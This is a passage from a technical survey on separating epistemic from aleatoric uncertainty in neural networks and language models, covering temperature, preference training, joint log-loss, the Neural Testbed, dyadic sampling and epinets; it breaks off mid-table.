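Either every scan in the group is ambiguous, so that each label is like a coin toss, or half of the scans clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly don't. Any particular sequence of $n$ labels has probability $2^{-n}$ in both cases, so no test on the labels can distinguish the two explanations, even with a million scans. Predicting 50% is the best this network can do in either case, and that prediction is perfectly calibrated, with a log-loss of 0.693 nats. But the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric if the scans are ambiguous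 and entirely epistemic if they are clear. A second doctor's opinion on each scan would show which explanation is right.

This argument depends on the network being unable to tell the scans apart. If the clear cases share a visible feature, a better network may learn to use it. Suppose a new network divides the group in two and correctly predicts 90% for one half and 10% for the other. The log-loss on new scans drops from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so at least 0.368 nats of the old uncertainty was epistemic. The remaining 0.325 nats could be of either kind. Single labels can therefore prove that uncertainty was epistemic once a better network has removed it, but failing to remove uncertainty does not prove that it is aleatoric.

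A network may also have too little data to find a pattern that exists. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) studies inputs with $d$ features whose labels are either coin flips or follow a noiseless linear rule. It proves that, without assumptions about how the features correlate, no method can distinguish the two cases with probability better than 2/3 from $c \cdot d$ examples, for some constant $c$.

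*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) points out that if the probability of a label follows a known type of formula, such as a linear regression, ordinary statistics can put a confidence interval around it. A narrow interval around a 50% prediction then suggests that the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, while a wide one suggests that much of it is epistemic. The interval may be wrong if the probability doesn't follow the assumed formula.

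With language models, the question often indicates how many right answers there are. Everyone has exactly one birth date, so if a model gives varied dates, the uncertainty is epistemic. A system could in principle combine semantic entropy with an estimate of how many good answers a question has. The proof by Tomov and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because knowing that there is only one right answer excludes most of the possible true answer distributions that the proof relies on. This approach would help much less with the diabetes question, where several answers are right and the model may still have their proportions wrong.

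The X-ray argument also fits common facts less well than rare ones, because a language model's training text may state a common fact hundreds of times. The data then contains evidence about how answers vary, even though an ordinary prediction cannot represent how much evidence there was.

### Changing the variety without changing the knowledge

Anyone who runs a language model can change the variety of its answers with a single setting, the *temperature*. The model first computes a score $l_i$ for each possible next token. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives the formula that turns these scores into probabilities at temperature $T$:

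$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_m e^{l_m/T}}.$$

At $T=1$ the model samples from its original prediction. As $T$ approaches zero it always picks the most likely token, and at very high $T$ all tokens become equally likely. If the sotorasib answers were single tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their entropy would be 0.59 nats at $T=0.5$, 0.90 at $T=1$ and 1.04 at $T=2$. The weights are the same at every temperature, so these changes in entropy don't reflect any change in what the model has learned about sotorasib.

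*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows with a toy language model that longer answers can even become less varied as the temperature rises. Suppose a model admits ignorance 10% of the time and otherwise guesses one of a hundred equally likely dates, and its first word determines which it does. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the share of admissions to 25%. The dates remain equally likely, so the entropy of the answers falls from 4.47 to 4.02 nats.

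Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to how they sampled, but others have found large effects. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy's score for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.548 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.773 at 1.4. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) warns that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add unrelated noise. Choosing the right temperature can make wrong answers easier to detect, but variety still doesn't measure ignorance when a question has many right answers.

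There is good reason to prefer a temperature of 1 for *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. For nearly all the base models they tested, the share of answers in the largest group matched how often that answer was right. They argue that if a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its largest group held 70% of the answers, it could lower its log-loss by being less confident, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. This requires the model to be able to predict its answer before it starts writing.

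Step-by-step reasoning breaks that condition. When base models reasoned through grade-school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was only slightly more common than the next. Much of the variety came from how individual attempts went, and little of it showed that the model could not solve the problem.

Most people use models that have had further training on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains why both methods reduce variety. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $r$ the reward, the ideal result of either method is

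$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how close the new model must stay to the old one and is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose the original model uses two synonyms equally often, and 60% of people prefer one of them. Under the standard model of preferences, $e^{r}$ is then 1.5 times as large for the preferred word. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ to 1, and the trained model uses that word 98% of the time. It has learned a mild preference, and has no new facts that would justify such confidence.

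Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the base version and the one trained only to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the variety of meanings in a model's outputs kept falling during reinforcement learning.

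In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counted how often all ten answers to a question fell into one group. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Model | Share of questions with only one group |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, chat version | 28.5% |
| Zephyr, base | 0.0% |
| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 4.0% |
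| Tulu 3, after DPO and further reinforcement learning | 0.5% |

Semantic entropy is zero on every question where the model repeats the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Raising the temperature helped only partly. In Liu's main experiment, the share of such questions fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

The size of the effect clearly depends on the training recipe, and also on how it is measured. Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs, so two wordings of the same answer could count as different. Some of the gap between base and chat models may therefore come from more uniform wording. Grouping by sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) raised the share in the main experiment from 40% to 79%.

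*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that, for the same increase in uncertainty per token, the variety of meanings rose nearly three times as much in fine-tuned models as in base models. The same token-level uncertainty therefore corresponds to different amounts of variety in the two kinds of model, so a threshold set on one may not suit the other.

Even the wording of a request affects how varied a model's answers are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended requests. They found that part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, with no further training.

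## How does predicting several answers jointly reveal what a model does not know?

A second doctor's opinion on each X-ray would show whether the scans were ambiguous or clear. A model can predict both opinions together before anyone collects the second. This joint prediction must include the chance that the two doctors agree, which a prediction of one opinion leaves out.

### A drawing that may be a rabbit or a duck

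*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an ambiguous drawing. A network predicts how a random person would label it and gives "rabbit" and "duck" a probability of 0.5 each. People may be split between the two labels, or they may all give the same label and the network was trained on too little data to predict which.

If people are split, the labels from two random people are independent, and each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25:

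| Independent table | Second person: rabbit | Second person: duck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: rabbit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First person: duck | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If everyone agrees, the two labels always match:

| Diagonal table | Second person: rabbit | Second person: duck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: rabbit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First person: duck | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
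| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The totals in both tables are the marginal predictions, and they are all 0.5. The tables differ in the probability that the second person says "rabbit" once the first person has said it. In the independent table, this probability stays at 0.5, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the diagonal table, it rises to 1, so the uncertainty was epistemic and a single label removed it.

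An ordinary network can only multiply its marginal predictions, which always gives the independent table. An ensemble can do better if each member multiplies its own predictions before anyone averages them. For $\tau$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$ with answers $y_1,\dots,y_\tau$, the joint prediction is

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_m(y_t \mid x_t).$$

Two members, one sure of "rabbit" and one sure of "duck", produce the diagonal table. Members that give "rabbit" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce something in between, with 0.41 for each matching pair and 0.09 for each mismatch. One "rabbit" label then raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.82. (An epinet replaces the list of members with a random input to a small added network.)

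Joint prediction is related to the mutual information of an ensemble. When two members give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, seeing the first label reduces the entropy of the second by 0.222 nats on average. The ensemble's mutual information is higher, at 0.368 nats, because one label doesn't show for certain which member is right.

### Scoring a joint prediction

*Joint log-loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the whole combination of answers that occurred, $-\log \hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)$. With a single answer, it is ordinary log-loss, also called marginal log-loss.

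Suppose that both people say "rabbit". The independent table gave that pair a probability of 0.25, so its loss is $-\log 0.25 = 1.386$ nats. The diagonal table gave it 0.5, so its loss is 0.693 nats. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning, and Active Sampling* (Kirsch, Kossen and Gal, 2022) explains the difference by writing joint log-loss as a sum of ordinary log-losses, in which the model predicts each label given the earlier ones. With the diagonal table, the first label adds 0.693 nats and later matching labels add nothing, whereas every label adds 0.693 nats with the independent table. After ten matching labels, the total loss is 0.693 nats for the diagonal table and 6.93 nats for the independent one.

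If people really are split evenly, two labels differ half the time. The diagonal table assigns zero probability to a mismatch, so its loss becomes infinite at the first disagreement. Ten random labels will almost always include one, since they all match only about once in 500 attempts.

| Prediction | Loss if two labels match | Loss if they differ | Average loss if people are split |
|---|---|---|---|
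| Independent table | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Diagonal table | 0.693 | infinite | infinite |
| Members at 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.892 | 2.408 | 1.650 |

Marginal log-loss is 0.693 nats per label in every case, so it cannot rank these predictions.

For a single pair of labels, joint log-loss penalizes a model much more for mistaking randomness for ignorance than for mistaking ignorance for randomness. For a querying imitator, the second mistake is the more dangerous one, because the imitator then acts when it should query. A good average joint log-loss is therefore useful evidence about the imitator but doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

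### From predictions to decisions

Osband and colleagues justify joint log-loss with two theorems about decisions. One is that a model can have the lowest possible marginal log-loss and still make decisions no better than guessing. They prove it with a game. In the smallest version, the player guesses both people's labels and wins if exactly one guess is right. If everyone agrees about the drawing, guessing "rabbit, duck" always wins and guessing "rabbit, rabbit" always loses. A model that uses the independent table gives all four guesses a 50% chance of winning, so a player who relies on it has no reason to prefer any of them and wins half the time.

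The game is contrived, and bad decisions lose a smaller share of the reward in its longer versions. With $\tau$ labels, random guessing earns $1 - 1/\tau$ of the possible reward, or 90% when $\tau = 10$. The theorem shows that good marginal predictions can lead to bad decisions, but not how often they do.

*From Predictions to Decisions* gives a more natural example. A service recommends two of four films to a user of unknown type. The goal is for the user to enjoy at least one.

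| Film | Chance that type 1 enjoys it | Chance that type 2 enjoys it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Marginal predictions favour C and D, but a user of either type enjoys neither of those films 13.5% of the time. This almost never happens with A and B, because each type of user likes one of them. To identify A and B as the better pair, the service has to predict the user's reactions to both films together.

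The other theorem gives a guarantee. Let $P$ be the joint prediction of a perfect Bayesian learner with the same data, and $\hat P$ the model's. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the chosen action and the labels, then acting on $\hat P$ costs at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P)}$$

in expected reward, compared with acting on $P$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $\hat P$ give to any event. The model can then misjudge the expected reward of an action by at most $\delta$. At worst it undervalues the best action by $\delta$ and overvalues the one it picks by $\delta$, so it loses at most $2\delta$. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality shows that $2\delta$ is no larger than the square root above.

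A divergence of 0.005 nats therefore guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. At 0.5 nats the bound reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. Joint log-loss ranks models in the same order as this divergence because the two differ by the same amount for every model. But calculating the bound from a model's joint log-loss requires knowing the perfect learner's joint log-loss too.

Joint predictions matter even more for a system that makes repeated choices. *From Predictions to Decisions* describes a row of $K$ slot machines. All but the last pay out at random half the time, and the last either always pays or never does. A sensible player tries the last machine first, because one try shows whether to stay with it. Marginal predictions are 50% for every machine, so a player with only these needs a number of tries proportional to $K$ to find that machine. A querying imitator has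 the same problem when deciding which questions are worth asking.

The paper also proves a guarantee for repeated choices, using a version of Thompson sampling (a method that draws one hypothesis from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true). If the model's joint predictions over $\tau$ rounds are within $\epsilon$ nats of the perfect learner's, its average loss per step in the long run is at most

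$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

With ten machines, $\tau$ has to reach 5,000 before the left-hand term falls to 0.1. Experiments usually score ten labels at a time, so this theorem doesn't cover them, and whether ten labels are enough is an empirical question.

### The Neural Testbed

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested methods on problems where the true probabilities are known. They generated a random network with two layers of 50 units, which gives the true probabilities of two labels at every point in a plane. They drew between 1 and 1,000 labelled points from the network, trained a method on them, and measured the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the method's predictions. They did this for single labels and for sets of ten labels at random points, then averaged the results over the training-set sizes and three levels of noise.

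| Method | How it represents uncertainty | KL, one label | KL, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | It doesn't | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | Networks trained from different starting points | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | Switches off random units when predicting | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | Learns a mean and a spread for each weight | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | Generates the weights from a random input | 0.130 | 1.107 |
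| Ensemble with prior functions | Adds a fixed random network to each member | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | Adds noise to training to sample from the posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

All seven methods were about 79% accurate and had nearly the same single-label scores. When predicting ten labels jointly, however, three of the most popular Bayesian methods (ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop) did no better than a plain network. The ten-label divergence of these three was about ten times their single-label divergence, as expected of a method that treats labels as independent. Their predictions varied, but the variation captured almost nothing about how the labels depend on one another.

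Adding prior functions to the ensemble reduced its ten-label divergence by 25%, with most of the benefit coming when there were few training points. Langevin sampling did best, as theory predicts, since it would recover the exact posterior with unlimited computation. However, it needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

The gaps are large by the theorem's standard. The plain network's ten-label divergence is 0.42 nats higher than Langevin sampling's, and a perfect learner would do at least as well as Langevin sampling. The theorem's upper limit on the reward the plain network could lose is therefore at least 92% of the available reward.

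Osband and colleagues also tested the methods on decisions, having them choose among 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, with random networks again determining the rewards. Each method used Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps. They measured *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Regret correlated strongly with the ten-label score on the original two-dimensional test, but not significantly with the single-label score. This is good evidence that ten labels are enough to be informative, but it is limited because they left out Langevin sampling as too slow, and the comparison is mostly between two methods with good joint predictions and four without.

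The results also held when the random networks had other widths or activation functions. Joint scores stayed highly correlated across these variants, while single-label scores sometimes reversed. But every variant generated its data with a random network much like the ones that the methods train, so the results may not hold as well on real data.

### Why random test inputs stop working

The ten labels in the Neural Testbed belong to random points in a plane, where some are likely to be close together. With more input dimensions, random points are nearly always far apart, so the label of one is little evidence about the label of another. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. After one head, a good predictor raises the probability of another head from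 1/2 to 2/3 for the same coin and leaves the other coins at 1/2. But if the bag holds 1,000 coins and the test tosses ten at random, the same coin comes up twice in only about 4% of tests. In the rest, a predictor that learns nothing from the tosses does as well as a perfect one.

The same problem appears in simple statistical models. For logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even with 10,000 random inputs, the perfect predictor's divergence was still more than half that of a predictor that always answered 50/50.

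This helps explain an earlier objection that marginal scores almost entirely determine joint ones in practice. *From Predictions to Decisions* attributes this finding to *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang et al., 2020), which studies how well models predict the correlations between different inputs and proposes other ways to score them. Kirsch and colleagues agree that the finding is likely to hold for random batches, since the labels in a varied dataset reveal little about one another. The objection is therefore right about random inputs, but a test can use inputs selected in other ways.

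Repeating one input ten times doesn't work either. A predictor that assumes all the coins in the bag have the same bias would get a perfect score on tests that use one coin at a time. But after nine heads from one coin, it would give heads a probability of 10/11 on a coin that nobody has tossed.

*Dyadic sampling* avoids both problems by drawing two random inputs and then picking from these two at random until the batch has ten. About 99.8% of batches contain both inputs, usually several times each. To score well, the model must learn from earlier labels of one input without wrongly applying them to the other. In the logistic regression problem, batches of ten were enough to separate the perfect predictor from the poor ones at every dimension tested.

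With 100-dimensional inputs in the Neural Testbed, random batches of ten showed no significant differences between methods. With dyadic batches, the methods differed clearly and ranked in the same order as in the original two-dimensional test. Osband and colleagues then used ten real datasets, ranging from measurements of irises to small photographs. Marginal scores again showed no significant differences, while dyadic scores differed widely and correlated at 0.94 with scores on the synthetic test.

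Researchers still use the method. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses joint log-loss on dyadic batches of ten to compare ways of estimating uncertainty when choosing which inputs to label.

### Limits of the score

A joint log-loss measures a model's predictions on the test inputs and may not reflect its predictions on others. In Young's two-region example, labels in region 0 are coin flips, while those in region 1 depend on a hidden bit. A test that draws only from region 0 gives the same score to a model that accounts for the hidden bit and to one that treats every label as random.

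Dyadic batches also miss patterns that involve more than two inputs. Suppose three drawings always include an even number of ducks. Any two labels are independent, but together they determine the third. A model that misses this pattern can still have a perfect dyadic score. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that some models could do well on dyadic batches and badly on large random ones. They argue that pairs are usually enough, and show that pairs suffice for Gaussian processes (a standard family of random functions), in which pairwise correlations determine everything else.

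Real data brings a bigger problem for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The synthetic tests can draw a new label each time an input repeats, but most real datasets have only one label per input, so the tests reuse it. If the rabbit-duck drawing appeared five times in a batch, all five labels would match, and the diagonal table would score higher even if people were evenly split. The score would reward a model for treating a random outcome as unknown. This matters little for standard image datasets, where identical images nearly always get the same label, as Osband and colleagues note. Even so, scores on real data provide evidence about whether a model recognises its own ignorance, but hardly any about whether it recognises randomness.

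A model could also score well on exact copies just by learning to spot repeated images, so in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped each copy. The models they compared still ranked in the same order.

Having only one label per input limits training as well as testing. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out that a model that predicts numbers, if trained on such data, can estimate only the total uncertainty without assumptions about how the data arose. The methods in the Neural Testbed also trained on one label per input, so any dependence in their joint predictions had to come partly from assumptions. Random prior functions are assumptions of this kind, and they may suit data from random networks better than they suit photographs or text.

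A good joint prediction should also indicate how to update a model's predictions when new labels arrive. Kirsch and colleagues tested this by training a network with dropout on a few handwritten digits and then giving it five more labelled images. They retrained one version on the new images and updated another using the joint prediction, giving more weight to those of its 10,000 sampled networks that had predicted the new labels well.

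| New images | Change in log-loss, joint prediction | Change in log-loss, retraining | Change in accuracy, joint prediction | Change in accuracy, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be informative | +0.16 | −0.062 | −5.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Random | 0.00 | −0.075 | 0.0 points | +1.8 points |

With informative images, the joint prediction did worse than ignoring the new labels. The experiment was preliminary and used only one dataset and one method, dropout, which also did badly on the Neural Testbed. Kirsch and colleagues consider dyadic sampling too easy a test, because it only checks how a model updates on two inputs at a time. They also note that marginal log-loss is the right measure for a model that will never update.

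Retraining can also make a network's predictions inconsistent with each other. Suppose a network predicts "rabbit" with probability 0.5, and would predict it with probability 0.9 after retraining on one "rabbit" label and 0.3 after retraining on one "duck" label. Its average prediction after retraining would be 0.6 rather than its present 0.5, so no two-by-two table fits both its present prediction and its future ones.

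*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such conflicts affect decisions. Its test is modelled on the Neural Testbed, but each model is used to choose one of ten batches of inputs to label. Two formulas for the value of a batch always agree for an exact Bayesian learner, but for eight approximate models they led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. The loss from a disagreement depended mainly on the model's accuracy, and averaged 0.030 nats for Bayes by Backprop and 0.0035 nats for a transformer trained to imitate Bayesian prediction. Consistency between present and future predictions does not guarantee accuracy, since a learner can update perfectly within a set of hypotheses that are all false.

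No single test is likely to settle which method measures epistemic uncertainty best. Paplhám (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared how well uncertainty scores detect unfamiliar inputs, help choose data to label, and predict how much worse a model does than the best possible predictor. Which methods did well depended on the test. Paplhám concludes that researchers should state which decision an estimate is meant to support. Joint log-loss suits decisions in which one answer can inform the next, such as whether to ask a question. It is less relevant to a system that only needs to recognise an unfamiliar image.

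All the tests above used a fixed list of labels, and free text is harder to score. If a model always gives the right fact but words it in one of ten equally likely ways, the log loss on a pair of answers is 4.61 nats, all of it from the wording. The two rabbit-duck tables differ by only 0.69 nats when the labels match, so small errors in predicting the wording could hide a difference of that size.

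Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, would remove the part of the loss due to wording. But if none of the samples has the correct meaning, that meaning's estimated probability is zero and the loss is infinite.

A single language model has no ensemble members to average over, but it could still make a joint prediction if the first answer were put in its prompt before it gave probabilities for the second. The result would depend on whether the model uses the first answer as evidence or merely repeats it.

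## How does an epinet add joint predictions to an existing network?

An ensemble makes joint predictions by averaging over its members, but this requires training, storing and running several full networks. An *epinet* is a small network that serves a similar purpose when added to a single existing network. It takes a random list of numbers as an extra input, and each list gives a different version of the prediction. Osband and colleagues introduced epinets in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, first released in 2021 and published at a conference in 2023.

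### A random input in place of ensemble members

An ordinary network with weights $\theta$ turns an input $x$ into an output $f_\theta(x)$, a list of scores with one score per answer. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. An *epistemic neural network* computes $f_\theta(x,z)$ instead, where the *epistemic index* $z$ comes from a fixed distribution $P_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. Its joint prediction for $\tau$ inputs is

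$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \int P_Z(dz) \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_t,z)\big)_{y_t}.$$

The network uses the same $z$ for all $\tau$ inputs, so it multiplies their probabilities for each $z$ and then averages the products over $z$. For the rabbit-duck drawing, this gives the independent table if the output doesn't depend on $z$, and the diagonal table if every positive $z$ gives "rabbit" and every negative $z$ gives "duck". In practice, the average is over many random draws of $z$ (1,000 in the main experiments).

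An ensemble is an epistemic neural network in which $z$ is the index of a randomly chosen member. A *Bayesian neural network*, which has a probability distribution over its weights, is also an epistemic neural network, because $z$ can be the random numbers used to sample its weights.

Adding an epinet can produce predictions that no distribution over the base network's weights can reproduce. Osband and colleagues prove this with a base network that computes $\theta^\top x$, which is always zero at $x=0$. Adding a multiple of $z$ makes the output vary there, which no distribution over $\theta$ can do. The result is limited, since a base network with an adjustable constant could reproduce this example. In practice, it means a designer can represent uncertainty about a prediction without representing uncertainty about millions of weights.

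### The parts of an epinet

With an epinet, the output is a sum of three terms:

$$f_\theta(x,z) = \underbrace{\mu_\zeta(x)}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L_\eta(\tilde x,z)}_{\text{learnable part}} + \underbrace{\sigma^P(\tilde x,z)}_{\text{fixed prior network}}.$$

The features $\tilde x$ are usually the values in the base network's last hidden layer, sometimes together with the input. The base network doesn't use $z$, so it has to run only once per input, and only the small networks run again for each new $z$.

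The base network can be trained beforehand and frozen, or trained together with the epinet. In joint training, the algorithm treats $\tilde x$ as fixed when it adjusts the epinet (a *stopped gradient*), so these adjustments don't reshape the base network's features. Osband and colleagues found that stopping the gradient more reliably gave good performance on new data.

The learnable part is a small network that takes $\tilde x$ and $z$ and produces a matrix, which it multiplies by $z$ to get one score per answer. Its output typically starts close to zero. The prior network has random weights that never change, and it makes the epinet's output vary with $z$ before training.

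### How training removes the variation

Training uses ordinary log-loss on one label at a time, averaged over several values of $z$, plus a penalty on large weights. This still teaches the network about pairs of labels because the prior network shifts the prediction differently for each $z$, and the learnable part can learn to cancel these shifts only where there is data.

Suppose that $z$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability, and that the prior network shifts the log-odds of "rabbit" by $2z$. For a drawing unlike any in the training data, the base network gives even odds and the learnable part adds nothing. The probability of "rabbit" is then 0.88 if $z = +1$ and 0.12 if $z = -1$. The average is 0.5, but if the drawing is labeled "rabbit" once, the probability that a second label for it is also "rabbit" rises to 0.79.

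Now suppose the training data has many labels for this drawing, half of them "rabbit". Log-loss is lowest if both versions predict 0.5, so the learnable part adds $-2$ for one and $+2$ for the other. The average prediction is still 0.5, but seeing another label no longer changes it. If all the labels were "rabbit", both versions would move close to 1. In either case, the predictions no longer vary with $z$, and any remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

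Drawings with similar features get similar corrections, so the variation also shrinks near the training data. The variation can remain further away, but isn't guaranteed to. If the base network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one, the learnable part applies the same correction to both.

### Linear regression, where the method is exact

Osband and colleagues prove that the procedure can recover an exact Bayesian posterior in one setting. The labels follow $y_i = \nu^\top x_i + \epsilon_i$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma_0^2$ on each unknown coefficient in $\nu$. All three parts of the network are linear. The loss for example $i$ and index $z$ is

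$$\big(f_\theta(x_i,z) - y_i - \sigma c_i^\top z\big)^2,$$

plus a weight penalty set by $\sigma$ and $\sigma_0$. Each $c_i$ is a random vector of length 1 that stays the same throughout training. Each $z$ therefore trains on slightly different labels, with added noise of the same size as the real noise. As the number of entries in $z$ grows, the distribution of the network's predictions converges to the exact posterior.

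The smallest case shows why. Suppose that the task is to estimate a single number from $N$ noisy measurements, with $\sigma = \sigma_0 = 1$. The exact posterior variance is $1/(N+1)$. Minimising the loss gives an estimate that varies with $z$ as

$$z^\top\,\frac{p + c_1 + \dots + c_N}{N+1},$$

where $p$ is the prior network's own random vector of length 1. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of the sum is close to $N+1$, and the variance comes out at about $(N+1)/(N+1)^2 = 1/(N+1)$. The match is only approximate for a short $z$. With 30 entries and nine measurements, the variance is typically off by about a quarter.

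Without the added label noise, only $p$ would remain in the sum, and the variance would be $1/(N+1)^2$. After nine measurements that is 0.01 instead of the correct 0.1, so the epinet would greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its estimate. Osband and colleagues still used plain log-loss in their main classification experiments. They argue that it is enough for many problems with little label noise, including image benchmarks. For noisier data, they suggest leaving out a different random subset of the examples for each $z$.

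The theorem also assumes that the designer knows the noise level $\sigma$, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) describes an epinet that estimates the noise instead. A separate output predicts the variance of the noise at each input, and $z$ changes only the average prediction. This gives each kind of uncertainty its own part of the network, but one label per input may not be enough to tell which kind accounts for a surprising label.

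The match is weaker outside linear regression. Osband and colleagues added a linear epinet to logistic regression and compared it with a slow sampling method that should be close to exact. The two methods gave broadly similar maps of uncertainty, but with significant differences. The linear epinet's distribution over the weights is always Gaussian, while the true posterior after yes-or-no labels is not. Osband and colleagues expect nonlinear epinets to do better.

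### Tests on photographs

On the synthetic problems of the Neural Testbed, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with a model less than twice the size of one of those networks. The larger test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Osband and colleagues froze the weights of four pretrained image classifiers called ResNets, which had 50 to 200 layers.

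The index $z$ had 30 entries, and the learnable part had one hidden layer of 50 units. The prior network combined a fixed network with the same design as the learnable part and 30 small random networks that read the image directly, so the predictions for two images with identical features could still vary differently with $z$. Training the epinet took 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for each ResNet.

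The epinets barely changed the classification error or the marginal log-loss, but they greatly improved joint log-loss on dyadic batches of ten. On that measure they beat an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50s while using fewer parameters than two of those networks combined. Running the epinet 1,000 times per image took less than half of the model's total computation. The paper shows these losses only in charts, but the gaps are wide, and the results on two smaller image datasets were similar.

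Osband and colleagues also tuned four other methods for joint log-loss, and none matched the epinet. The best of the four came close to the 100-member ensemble. That method was developed to model noise in labels, yet they point out that its formula is a special case of an epinet. So whether a random input represents ignorance depends on how the network is trained and used, not on whether its designer calls it epistemic.

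ImageNet can't settle that question, because the dyadic test reuses each photograph's single label and so favours a model that treats nearly all its uncertainty as epistemic. Consistent with this concern, the paper reports that lowering the softmax temperature after training improved the epinet's scores, and that joint log-loss improved most.

If two values of $z$ give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, halving the temperature changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01. The average stays at 0.5, but the epistemic share of the entropy rises from 53% to 90% without any further training. Osband and colleagues also tuned the temperature of the ResNets and ensembles, so the comparison between methods is fair. But the best temperature for photographs with reused labels may be wrong for questions on which people disagree.

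### Unfamiliar and altered images

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the same trained epinets, without further training, on images unlike the training data.

| Test images | Single predictions | Joint log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs selected because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong | Accuracy below 10%, about the same as the ResNets alone | Much better than ResNets and ensembles |
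| ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other damage | Error about the same as the ResNets alone | Much better than ResNets and ensembles |
| Objects from none of the 1,000 classes | Detection slightly better than the ResNets, but not much better than chance | Not measured |

In the top row, the epinet's joint predictions improved, although it still misclassified more than nine images in ten. Knowing that labels are likely to agree can improve joint predictions without identifying the correct label.

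The bottom row is the most worrying for a system that should ask for help. The ResNets and ensembles were more confident about the unknown objects than about ordinary photographs, and the epinet's confidence barely separated the two. However, the test used only the highest class probability after averaging over $z$. It didn't measure whether the predictions varied more with $z$ on unknown objects, which is the signal an epinet is built to provide.

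Lu and colleagues consider the epinet useful but far from a full solution. They suggest a stronger prior that accounts for unfamiliar inputs, for instance by also training on altered images.

### Choosing the prior network

The prior network determines how much the predictions vary where there is no data. In the example with two values of $z$, its scale alone decides how uncertain the network appears about an unfamiliar drawing:

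| Shift in log-odds | Probabilities of "rabbit" | Probability of a second "rabbit" after one | Mutual information (nats) |
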